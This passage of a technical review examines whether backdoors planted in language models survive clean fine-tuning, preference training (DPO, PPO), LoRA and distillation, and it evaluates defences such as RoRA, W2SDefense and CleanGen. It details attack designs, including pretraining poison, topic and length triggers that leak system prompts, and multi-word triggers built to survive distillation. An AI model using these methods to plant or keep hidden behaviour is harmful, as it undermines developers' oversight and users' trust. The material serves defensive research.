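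These results fit the idea that a trigger with several parts is hard to remove, since clean text almost never contains the full combination. But the method of planting the backdoor may matter more. Weight editing had damaged the models' ordinary performance. The edited Llama-2 models were 68% to 76% accurate on clean inputs before clean fine-tuning and 89% to 94% accurate after it. The model with the composite trigger was already 91% accurate, so fine-tuning had far fewer errors to correct. Fine-tuning may have removed the edited backdoors because it had to retrain those models on the task.

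The chatbot experiments give this idea some further support. After clean fine-tuning, an attack that spreads its triggers over several turns of a conversation still had a success rate of 55% in the DeepSeek model, 22% in GPT2-XL and 18.5% in Llama-2. Two other attacks on the same chat data fell to 18% or less in all three models. However, the multi-turn attack had also been more successful before fine-tuning in two of the models.

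Researchers have tested topic triggers less against plain clean fine-tuning. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) expected topic triggers to be harder to remove than inserted words, because the signal is spread across the whole prompt. They made Llama-2 write negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and had another language model score how negative its answers were from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13.

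The strongest topic attack was Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI). The attacker adds an instruction such as "describe this politician negatively" to prompts on the topic, collects a capable model's answers, and trains the victim model on the prompts and answers without the instruction. Two versions of the attack had average negativity scores of 0.37 and 0.48, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for attacks using inserted words. After treatment with CROW, VPI models remained clearly more negative than the clean model.

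The result does not show that topic triggers are inherently persistent, because VPI began with a much stronger effect. Das and colleagues attribute that strength to training on answers written by GPT-4. Two other topic attacks, trained on Llama-2's own answers, averaged only 0.21 to 0.29 before any defence. Some negativity also remained after CROW in one of the inserted-word attacks.

The *Lethe* experiments also include VPI. Clean fine-tuning worked well against the chat version, reducing attack success in Llama-2 from 43% to 3%. For a version that inserts a line of code in response to certain phrases, attack success fell only from 29% to 17% in Llama-2 and from 43% to 42% in the original Llama. In the DeepSeek model it fell from 10% to zero, but that backdoor was too weak initially to show much about durability. The Llama results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that malicious code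 can survive clean training that removes unwanted chat responses.

### Length and date triggers

Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in every test when the input was a few tokens over that threshold. They then fine-tuned it to classify news articles from AG's News, a task unrelated to the coding data they had used to poison it. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model classified articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model trained on the same task, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

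The fine-tuning data probably contained the trigger. Wen and colleagues used AG's News articles of 95 tokens or more in other tests, and any such article in the fine-tuning data would have paired a long input with a good answer. Even so, a substantial part of the backdoor survived. The model may have learned to behave well on long inputs only when classifying news, since a news article needing a label looks very different from a coding question.

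Broad triggers may also be less affected than narrow ones by training examples that contradict them. When Wen and colleagues mixed 100 correctly labelled examples that met the length condition into the poisoning data, the success rate dropped to 78% for a trigger requiring one exact length but stayed at 95% for a threshold trigger. The 100 examples all have the same length in the exact-length case, but are spread over many lengths in the threshold case. But everyday data contains far more inputs above a threshold than inputs of one particular length, so breadth can help or hurt the attacker.

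Date triggers that depend on knowledge of events seem easier to remove than simpler triggers. Researchers at MATS, an AI safety training programme, built backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could distinguish past events from future ones with 90% accuracy, so the models already had the information the trigger needs. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest examples (HHH SFT) worked well against these backdoors but poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, so date triggers may not be as easy to remove from today's largest systems.

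The backdoor may be fragile because a model can probably recognise a fixed string with more certainty than it can recognise that an event lies in the future. If so, some headlines would activate the backdoor only weakly, and a slight weakening would stop it. Clean data that contradicts the trigger is an unlikely cause, since HHH data would rarely include future headlines.

### Which generalizations hold

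These results do not fit a simple ranking of triggers by how hard they are to remove. Backdoors triggered by rare tokens survived almost untouched in Zhao and colleagues' experiments but nearly vanished in Cui and colleagues' experiments. In Hu and colleagues' largest terminal agent, a rare string ended with far lower attack success than an ordinary-looking file path with the same target behaviour. Syntactic triggers were fragile on some tasks and durable on others. The results for future headlines conflict with the claim that triggers based on meaning are harder to remove, and the main evidence for that claim compares backdoors of unequal strength.

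The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a backdoor tends to survive when it requires a combination of conditions that the clean data does not cover. The composite trigger and the secret-key backdoor both fit this description, but researchers did not compare either one with a simpler trigger of equal strength trained on the same data.

The situations that the clean data covers may therefore matter more to a defender than guesses about the trigger. The data should include coding tasks if the concern is malicious code, and tool use if the model will be deployed as an agent. The coding-agent experiments suggest that this can help, since clean SFT on coding tasks removed most of a backdoor that uploads credentials. However, this training took about fifty times as many updates as Kim and colleagues used, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the choice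 of data.

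## Poison planted early, followed by instruction and preference training

Most of the backdoors described so far were planted during fine-tuning. An attacker who can only post text on the web must instead plant the backdoor in the pretraining data, and it must then survive all the training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Few studies run the whole sequence, because pretraining a model costs far more than fine-tuning one.

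### The first test of a whole pipeline

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first such test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They used the public code for OLMo, an open family of language models, to pretrain models with 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. About 100 million of those tokens (0.1%) were poison, placed at random positions in the data. The poison consisted of imitation chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant's reply showed the target behaviour. An attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so the poison used the formats of five other models.

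Clean training then began with SFT on helpful answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and safe answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. It ended with DPO on the same two datasets. Each poisoned model had one of three backdoors.

| Target behaviour | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of replies with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% | No clear pattern |
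| Repeating the prompt, which could leak private text | Share of the prompt repeated | Above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a handwritten extraction prompt gets from a clean model; slightly less at 604 million | Larger models leak more |
| Complying with harmful requests (a jailbreak) | Share of replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No consistent difference from a clean model | No clear pattern |

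The gibberish backdoor also survived at much lower poisoning rates. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and poisoning only 0.001%, about a million tokens, still had a clear effect.

These results show which backdoors remained at the end, but not how much of each the clean training removed. The target behaviours are chat replies, and a model fresh from pretraining does not yet chat reliably, so Zhang and colleagues give only sample outputs from that stage. The models also had only 5% of OLMo's usual pretraining. The largest was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, below the common rule of thumb of 20, and Souly and colleagues mention this shortfall as a limitation of the Zhang study.

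### Why the jailbreak may have disappeared

Safety training acts directly on the jailbreak behaviour. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse, so it makes large errors on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and correcting those errors changes how it treats such requests in general. The safety data matched the poison unusually closely here because the harmful requests in the poison also came from HH-RLHF. After the poisoning, safety training taught the model opposite answers to the same kind of request.

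The clean data did not train the model against gibberish in this way. Both answers in an HH-RLHF pair are readable text, so learning to prefer one doesn't teach the model to avoid strings of random characters. The model also produces such strings only when the trigger is present, so SFT has no such errors to correct.

However, the jailbreak backdoor may have been weak from the start. Before any clean training, the 7-billion-parameter model repeated prompts almost perfectly, but its sample answer to a triggered request about smuggling cocaine was incoherent. Giving a coherent answer to a harmful request is harder than copying text or producing noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest their models may not have been capable enough to do this.

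The trigger also kept some of its effect. After SFT and DPO, harmful requests containing it often produced rambling nonsense, whereas a clean model answered the same requests coherently. A safety classifier finds little to flag in nonsense, so the attack counted as a failure. Kim and colleagues consider a backdoor removed only if the model answers as if the trigger were absent, so by their definition this one remained.

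### How preference training acts on a backdoor

SFT stops changing a model once the model gives the good answers with high probability. DPO behaves differently. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed reference model, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the reference restrains the model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, use the gradient of this loss to choose the most effective preference pairs to poison. It implies that each step moves the weights in the direction

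β w [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The weight w depends on how far the model has already moved from the reference towards the preferred answer. The two models are identical at the start, so w is ½ for every pair, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. DPO therefore still pushes a model that reliably refuses harmful requests away from the rejected, harmful answers. If those answers resemble the target behaviour, DPO acts against the backdoor without using the trigger.

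The two-parameter toy model shows how large the difference can be. In it, b = −6 is the general tendency to misbehave and v = 12 is the trigger's additional effect. Suppose that every preference pair contrasts a good answer with the target behaviour on a prompt without the trigger. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 then gives the following results.

| Training on trigger-free data | Gradient on b at the start | Steps to lower b from −6 to −14 |
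|---|---|---|
| SFT on good answers | 0.0025 | About 1.2 million |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | About 200 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.5 | About 3,000 |

In all three cases v is still 12, so even the fast version only suppresses the backdoor. With β = 1 the model starts faster but slows down sooner, because a smaller departure from the reference is enough to make the loss small.

The toy model overstates how well DPO works, because it has only two possible answers, so making one less likely makes the other more likely. A real model can learn to rank two particular texts without becoming much more likely to write anything like the preferred one. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows this with preference data that an attacker had poisoned. After DPO, two models favoured the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but attack success on new prompts reached only 30%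 and 7%. Clean DPO could likewise teach a model to rank a refusal above one harmful answer while leaving other harmful answers almost as likely as before.

PPO maximises the average reward of the model's own answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and KL measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's. PPO trains on answers the model writes itself, so it can penalise only behaviour that appears in those answers. A backdoored model almost never shows the target behaviour without the trigger, so the reward model rarely scores that behaviour. In the toy model, with a reward difference of 1 between good and bad answers, the initial pressure on b is about 0.0025, the same as in SFT.

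Using the poisoned model as the reference protects the backdoor only indirectly. Both formulas use the reference only on training prompts, where it behaves normally, so they never reward the target behaviour itself. But the reference keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the poisoned model's, which limits the broad changes that might disable the backdoor as a side effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoned preference data had more effect at lower values of β, because the model could move further from its starting point. A lower β might also increase the effect of clean data, though they did not test this.

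### Clean preference training after poisoned SFT

The clearest success for preference training comes from Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B) on 20,000 everyday instructions and 4,500 harmful requests, most paired with refusals. They added the trigger "I need an honest answer, no games" to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the harmful requests (90 examples) produced an attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused without the trigger.

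They then trained the models on the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. Attack success was near zero at every model size after either clean DPO or clean PPO. However, the PPO runs used the 2% poison, while the main DPO runs used 0.5%, or about 22 examples. The results cover clean DPO after heavier poisoning only for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where attack success was 0% at every poisoning level up to 4%. Most of the evidence that DPO can remove a strong backdoor of this kind therefore comes from the smallest model.

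The researchers counted nonsensical answers as failed attacks, so a model that rambled like those of Zhang and colleagues would also have scored zero. Rambling is a less likely explanation, though, because after clean DPO a separately trained clean reward model gave overlapping scores to answers with and without the trigger in the prompt. The researchers still conclude that preference training only deactivates the backdoor, because it returned when they poisoned the preference data too.

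The DPO result is expected from the gradient, since the rejected answers in HH-RLHF tend to be more harmful and the backdoor was meant to produce harmful answers. The PPO result is more surprising because a backdoored model rarely misbehaves without its trigger. The models may have learned to refuse one set of harmful requests but still answered some HH-RLHF prompts badly, which would have given PPO errors to correct.

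Another possible explanation is a broad change of style, as in the pirate training. The models' SFT refusals were formal apologies, while the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are often much more casual. When a user asks how to ambush Joe Biden, the preferred answer is "Ummm I have no idea. How could I do that?" A reward model trained on such pairs could change how the language model answers every prompt, including triggered ones. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

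### Preference data on another subject

Preference training had much less effect on the backdoor when its data was unrelated to it. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that reason step by step before answering. They altered the reasoning in 1% of the training examples, usually 10 out of 1,000, and left the questions and final answers correct. One resulting model recommended a fictional textbook when users asked how to study organic chemistry. The trigger was a topic, and the models did not behave this way when asked about other subjects.

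To test preference training, they applied DPO to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

| Model | Attack success | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| After one pass of DPO | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| After two passes | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The model lost about 15% of its original attack success and 20% of its score on MATH-500, which covers the same subject as the preference data. With 100 test questions, a measured rate near 60% is typically off by about five percentage points, so the fall in attack success is uncertain. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the new preference pairs conflicted with the style of reasoning the model had learned, which weakened both its useful and its malicious behavior. Further SFT on clean reasoning examples lowered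 attack success even less, from 81% to 80% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

Results were similar in other cases where the training data did not match the backdoor. DPO on unrelated preferences barely affected the insult backdoor that Li, Chen and colleagues planted. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), Xia, Shang and Zhang planted backdoors in Chinese-language counselling models that steer a user towards a treatment the attacker prefers, sometimes over many turns. The attack success rate remained substantial after clean DPO and PPO on 10,000 English safety pairs. The researchers point out that this data matched neither the language nor the subject of the backdoor.

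### What separates the successes from the failures

The main results differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | When the poison entered | Target behaviour | Preference data | Attack success before and after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | SFT, 90 examples | Harmful answers | Harmlessness | Above 90%, then near zero |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, DPO | SFT, 1% of examples | Recommending a product or similar | Mathematics | 60%, then 51% |
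| Zhang and colleagues, DPO | Pretraining, 0.1% of tokens | Gibberish | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Up to 100% afterwards |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | Pretraining, 0.1% of tokens | Running an attacker's script | Harmlessness | 92.0%, then 91.3% (best of 32 attempts) |

Overlap between the preference data and the target behaviour could explain the results in all four rows. The best support comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the jailbreak and gibberish backdoors had the same dose of poison and the same clean training but very different outcomes. However, the two backdoors also differed in difficulty, which could explain this instead.

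The amount of poison explains less. Chaudhari and colleagues typically used 10 poisoned examples, far fewer than the 90 whose effect PPO suppressed. The counts are not strictly comparable, because a reasoning example can be thousands of tokens long. Still, all of the SFT poisoning here was light compared with that in the Llama replication. Nobody has tested whether harmlessness training would also suppress a jailbreak backdoor planted with that much poison.

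The stage at which the poison enters matters partly because of the training that comes between it and preference training. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model trained on about 15,000 safe answers from HH-RLHF before DPO began, and the preference pairs came from the same dataset. A backdoor that survived those answers was unlikely to be very sensitive to more training on similar data. Sanderson and colleagues applied DPO directly after the poisoned SFT, so their backdoors had not gone through any such safe training first.

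The strength of the preference training also differed. Hu and colleagues ran about 220 DPO updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Sanderson and colleagues used a rate five times as high, and one pass through the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs takes about 2,700 updates. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate is about 60 times as large in the second case, so some of the apparent effect of overlap may come from more training.

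The form of the poisoned text also affects attack success. Hu and colleagues compared imitation chats, like those in the earlier study, with ordinary documents that state the rule as a fact, such as a programmer's note that a certain file path calls for the attacker's script. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, attack success at the end of training was 3.2% for the chats and 92.7% for the documents. The researchers suggest that clean chats overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. But attack success with the poisoned chats did not exceed a few per cent at any stage, so they may never have planted a usable backdoor.

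One result does not fit the overlap explanation well. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies training spread over several computers, one of them the attacker's. During SFT, the attacker repeatedly made small changes to the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model so that it would comply with unsafe requests. Later safety training on harmful requests opposed exactly that behaviour, but the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. When the attacker made the whole change at the start of SFT, the same safety training removed the behaviour. Overlap was equal in both cases, so the different outcomes must have come from how the backdoor developed during training.

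### Untested parts of the pipeline

Many developers now add a "midtraining" phase between pretraining and SFT, with a larger share of high-quality data. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this phase affects poison from pretraining. Their models and those of Zhang and colleagues went straight from pretraining to SFT.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is also incomplete. None of these studies tested PPO against a backdoor from pretraining, since both pretraining studies used DPO for their preference stage and the PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues began with poison in SFT. Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because it uses no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. That is a sound reason in a study of poisoning, but clean GRPO might still have suppressed their backdoor. The GRPO stage in the terminal-agent experiments used only 200 training tasks, each solved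 in a single turn, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that GRPO on software tasks mostly preserved whatever backdoor remained after SFT.

Commercial pipelines can be longer and ordered differently. The same paper describes how the software company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, using continued pretraining, a short SFT phase and large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. None of the experiments above tested whether a backdoor survives that sequence.

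The target behaviours have been simple too. The terminal agents had to reproduce one fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison could plant something more flexible, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the model edits. The jailbreak in the earlier study was the closest to that kind of behaviour, and it was also the one that 7-billion-parameter models failed to carry out coherently. A larger model with full pretraining might learn it properly, and the backdoor would then be much harder for safety training to remove.

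## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and small clean teacher models

Few people who adapt a large model can afford to train all of its weights, so clean fine-tuning in practice usually means parameter-efficient fine-tuning. LoRA usually multiplies its added matrix BA by a fixed scaling factor s, so the new weights are

W′ = W₀ + sBA.

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed in front of the embedded prompt. P-tuning works similarly, but a small trainable network produces the vectors. Twenty such vectors for a model of width 4,096 contain 81,920 numbers, compared with billions in the model.

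All three methods leave the attacker's weights unchanged, so deleting the added vectors, or subtracting sBA, restores the poisoned model exactly. Low rank does not prevent removal in principle. If an attacker planted a backdoor with a rank-16 LoRA, a defender's LoRA of the same rank on the same matrices could cancel it exactly. But nothing in clean data steers training toward that particular change.

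In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, LoRA fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove backdoors. Across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, attack success stayed between about 94% and 100%. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are unreliable because they are identical to those for LLaMA3 in the paper's main results, which give different figures for the Qwen model. The other sizes still show no sign that LoRA works better on smaller models.

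Other researchers found the same weakness when they tested clean fine-tuning as a baseline defence in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). After fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded on average 99.7% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.8% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Why LoRA changes so little

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, reject the common view that low rank is the main problem. They write the fine-tuned weights as

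W′ = W_clean + W_pois + sΔW,

where W_pois is the part of the poisoned weights that carries the backdoor and ΔW is the LoRA update BA. The update can defeat the backdoor in two ways. It can cancel W_pois directly, or it can strengthen the correct answer until that outweighs the attacker's. Cancellation requires some knowledge of the backdoor, so Luong and Chen study only the second way, which they call task dominance.

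Their analysis uses a linear classifier. The largest singular value of a matrix, σ, is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Let ρ_bd measure how strongly the poisoned weights favour the attacker's label on a triggered input. Let ρ_cl measure how strongly the LoRA update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can disturb that effect. According to their proposition, the correct label wins on triggered inputs once

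s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ),

where σ_pre belongs to the poisoned weights and σ_Δ to the update. Suppose that σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 1, ρ_bd is 0.3, ρ_cl is 0.25 and ρ_tr is 0.1. The threshold is then 2 × 20 = 40, whereas LoRA users often set s to 1 or 2.

The proposition needs a correction because it assumes only that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd. A backdoor with a true strength of 0.6 satisfies this assumption with ρ_bd = 0.3, but the formula then gives half the required threshold. The result holds if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength.

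Luong and Chen found that the largest singular values of LoRA updates to two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were far below those of the original weights in every layer. One reason they give for the small updates is that the poisoned models already did well on the new task. A BERT model poisoned on one set of reviews classified another set with 86% accuracy before any fine-tuning, so LoRA had few errors to correct. This cannot be the whole reason, because a LLaMA model poisoned on IMDB reviews scored only 51% on SST-2, close to guessing, yet LLaMA3 kept nearly all of its backdoor with the same two datasets in experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

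Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly drops part of the original weights, which forces the update to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the main directions of the original weights, and it scales the update up after training. They report substantially lower attack success with little loss of clean accuracy. The method needs neither the trigger nor a clean teacher.

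RoRA's penalty on overlap seems to conflict with *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, which attributes the failure of fine-tuning to backdoors that occupy directions orthogonal to the defender's update. That explanation implies that a lack of overlap protects the backdoor, whereas RoRA uses it to help defeat the backdoor. Both can be right, because an update must overlap with the backdoor to cancel it but can outweigh it without overlapping. RoRA outweighs the backdoor, so W_pois remains in the sum.

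### Training a large model to match a small clean one

Zhao and colleagues keep LoRA but change the training objective. Their method, W2SDefense ("W2S" stands for "weak to strong"), uses a small, trusted model as a teacher for the large poisoned one.

The defender first trains all the weights of a small teacher model on clean examples of the task. The teacher was BERT (110 million parameters) for classification, and some experiments used GPT-2 (124 million). Full training takes little compute at that size. The teacher's final hidden state, the vector used to compute its answer, has only 768 numbers, while LLaMA3's has 4,096, so a linear layer converts the teacher's vector h_T(x) into one of the larger size, z_T(x) = A h_T(x) + a.

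The defender then freezes the teacher and trains a LoRA on the poisoned model, the student, using clean examples and three losses:

L_label = − average of log p_S(y | x)

L_output = average of D(p_T(· | x), p_S(· | x))

L_feature = average of ‖h_S(x) − z_T(x)‖².

The label loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the output loss, D measures how far the student's probabilities over the possible answers are from the teacher's. The feature loss measures the squared distance between the two final hidden states. Training minimises a weighted sum,

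L = α L_label + β L_output + γ L_feature.

It ran for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

In LLaMA3, the rare-token backdoor on film reviews had an attack success rate of 99.78% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 2.20% with the small clean teacher. The remaining 2.20% could be ordinary classification errors.

Most of this effect came from the feature loss. In an ablation, LLaMA3 still had an attack success rate of 84.27% when it learned from the labels and the teacher's outputs, but only 5.39% when it learned from the labels and the teacher's features. The feature loss on its own was less effective in Qwen2.5, where the attack success rate was 32.56%.

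Full fine-tuning without a teacher cut attack success to 7.37% and 17.38% in two of the three large models but left most of the backdoor in the third. A defender who can train every weight may therefore do nearly as well without a teacher on some models, but cannot rely on this.

### Why clean inputs change triggered answers

Neither the teacher nor the student processes a triggered prompt during this training, so we need to explain why it changes the student's response to triggered prompts. Besides the information-bottleneck argument, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the student unlearns the backdoor by taking on the clean teacher's features. The ablation also fits a simpler explanation, that the feature loss disrupts the student's internal representations so much that the backdoor stops working.

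In the one-step theory, training on clean prompts changes the model's responses to triggered prompts only to the extent that the model makes errors on the clean ones. A poisoned classifier already labels clean prompts correctly, so L_label is small, and its outputs resemble those of any competent teacher, so L_output is small too. L_feature is large on every prompt, even when both models give the same answer, because nothing makes LLaMA3 represent a film review with the same 4,096 numbers as an enlarged BERT vector. Pirate training may work for the same reason.

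Such a change could disable a backdoor while leaving part of its mechanism intact, as a simplified picture shows. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed vector r to the final hidden state, and the model gets its log-odds from the inner product of that state with a readout vector w. The trigger then adds w · r to the log-odds, which corresponds to v = 12 in the toy model. Feature matching moves the information about the review into new directions, and if the readout is trainable, it has to change to match them. In the simplest case, r originally points along w, and the new readout w′ has the same length as w but a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, w′ · r would typically be about 12/64, or 0.19. With b still at −6, attack success would drop from 99.75% to about 0.3%, although the trigger still adds r to the hidden state.

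Replacing the clean BERT teacher with one that has random weights, while keeping the label loss and the rest of the training the same, would help to show whether clean knowledge or disruption removes the backdoor. The random teacher's features depend on the input but contain no learned knowledge of the task. Attack success should stay near the level left by ordinary LoRA if clean knowledge removes the backdoor, and fall about as far as it does with the clean teacher if disruption removes it. A teacher trained on an unrelated task, such as sorting news for a student that classifies film reviews, would be an intermediate case.

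For an even purer control without a second model, the defender could record the poisoned model's own hidden states on clean prompts, multiply them all by one random rotation, and train the model to produce the rotated versions. This adds no information about the task. In each of these tests, the weights should move about equally far and clean accuracy should end up similar, because a larger movement could remove the backdoor by itself. Zhao and colleagues tested no random or unrelated teacher, so their results do not show that the teacher's clean knowledge is what removes the backdoor.

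Some evidence suggests that a clean teacher is unnecessary. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) removed backdoors from image classifiers by using the poisoned model itself as the teacher. The poisoned model predicts well on clean images, so a student can safely copy those predictions. The student kept only part of the poisoned model's weights. After learning to match the teacher on clean images, it grouped triggered images with clean images of their true class.

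By contrast, distilling a poisoned model into an undisturbed copy of itself largely fails to remove the backdoor. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BeDKD* with BERT classifiers of film reviews. Attack success averaged 92.9% across six backdoors after distillation, compared with 66.5% after fine-tuning on clean labels. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher already matches the teacher's outputs, so distillation mainly keeps it as it is. Together, the two experiments suggest that disturbing the student matters more than cleaning the teacher, though one concerns images and the other text.

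A poisoned model can also act as its own clean teacher when the defender knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. A frozen copy of the poisoned model receives the prompt without the trigger, and the student learns to give the same predictions with and without the trigger. This trains directly for Kim and colleagues' definition of removal, but the method has to identify the trigger first.

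### An independent retest

Wu and colleagues also tested W2SDefense itself, using BERT classifiers as students, so the teacher and student were about the same size. The table averages results over six backdoors per task, including ones triggered by inserted words, an inserted sentence, a syntactic pattern and a poetic style.

| Task | Clean data for the teacher | Attack success after clean fine-tuning | Attack success after W2SDefense |
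|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 100,000 IMDB reviews | 66.5% | 27.3% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 24,783 posts from a hate-speech dataset | 84.4% | 17.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 8,000 AG News articles | 60.5% | 3.3% |

W2SDefense beat clean fine-tuning on every task, and average accuracy on clean inputs stayed within one percentage point of the undefended models. But it was far less effective against the film-review backdoors than the LLaMA3 results would suggest. The inserted sentence still triggered the backdoor 55.6% of the time on film reviews, compared with 6.3% on offensive posts and 0% on news, so the kind of trigger cannot explain the failure.

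The source of the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The news teacher had the fewest examples and the best results, and it was the only one trained on the same dataset as the task. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three tasks and they also differed in other ways.

The disruption explanation could also account for the weaker results. Teacher and student both started from BERT, so their features were probably more alike than those of BERT and LLaMA3, and the feature loss would have produced smaller errors. The good results on news are evidence against this, since those models were BERT too. Another possible reason is that Wu and colleagues were testing W2SDefense against their own method, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully.

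Their own method reduced attack success to 1.8% on film reviews, but it requires the poisoned training set, which someone who has only downloaded a model does not have. The method searches that set for poisoned examples and trains the model against them.

### Open-ended text

Most of the evidence for W2SDefense comes from classifiers, which choose among a few labels, but Zhao and colleagues also tested it on writing summaries and mathematics. For summaries, attack success was 95.62% without the defence and 0.19% with it. The teacher in these tests was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student, since BERT does not write text.

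That change makes the assumption of a clean teacher harder to justify. A defender can reasonably believe that an old, widely used copy of BERT does not share a backdoor with a new LLaMA model, but a small model from the same family as the suspect one may have been trained on the same web text. The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that poison in that text could affect the small model as easily as the large one. Luong and Chen also consider a clean teacher impractical in many cases.

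A small clean model can also protect a large one without further training. *CleanGen* (2024) uses the fact that a backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the text the attacker wants. During generation, CleanGen identifies suspicious tokens and replaces them with tokens from a less capable reference model. The backdoor stays in the weights, but less of the attacker's text reaches the user. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports that attack success with CleanGen was 3.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% in Gemma-2-9B, two models in which fine-tuning had barely reduced it.

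CleanGen also shows that a reference model can work even if it has a backdoor of its own, as long as a different attacker planted it. Two models with unrelated backdoors rarely misbehave on the same input, so each can be used to detect the other's backdoor. A backdoored teacher may also work in W2SDefense, where the main danger would be a teacher whose backdoor has the same trigger as the student's.

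In *Lethe*'s merging method, the defender trains the clean model on less than 10% of the data used for ordinary training. If merging were plain averaging, it would halve v in the toy model from 12 to 6. With b at −6 in both models, the trigger would then still produce the behaviour half of the time, so halving v would not be enough to remove a strong backdoor.

### When the teacher has the backdoor

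Distillation usually trains a small student on the outputs of a large teacher. If the large model might be backdoored, a defender could try to avoid copying the backdoor by training a fresh model only on the large model's answers to clean prompts. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* with six backdoored Llama-2 models that complied with harmful requests when triggered. They trained a clean Llama-2 chat model to match each teacher's probabilities on the Alpaca instructions.

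Attack success rates in the students were 0.7% to 5.7%. Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates of 10% to 37%. The sixth is more informative because its backdoor worked 93.3% of the time, while the backdoor in its student worked only 2.0% of the time. The triggers rarely occur in Alpaca, so the teachers' answers gave the students almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

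An attacker who expects distillation can get round this. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are each common in the data a defender is likely to use but rarely occur together. The teacher behaves normally when a prompt contains only one of these words, but the word slightly raises the probability of a harmful answer. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over thousands of prompts. When all the words appear together, the small effects combine. Attack success in the students reached about 60%, while most students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests. The backdoor often transferred even when the defender used a different dataset from the one the attacker had expected.

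The usual advice is to train a student model on the teacher's full probabilities because they contain more information than its text. A defender who follows this advice can also transfer the backdoor to the student, through information that would not show up in a sample of the teacher's answers.

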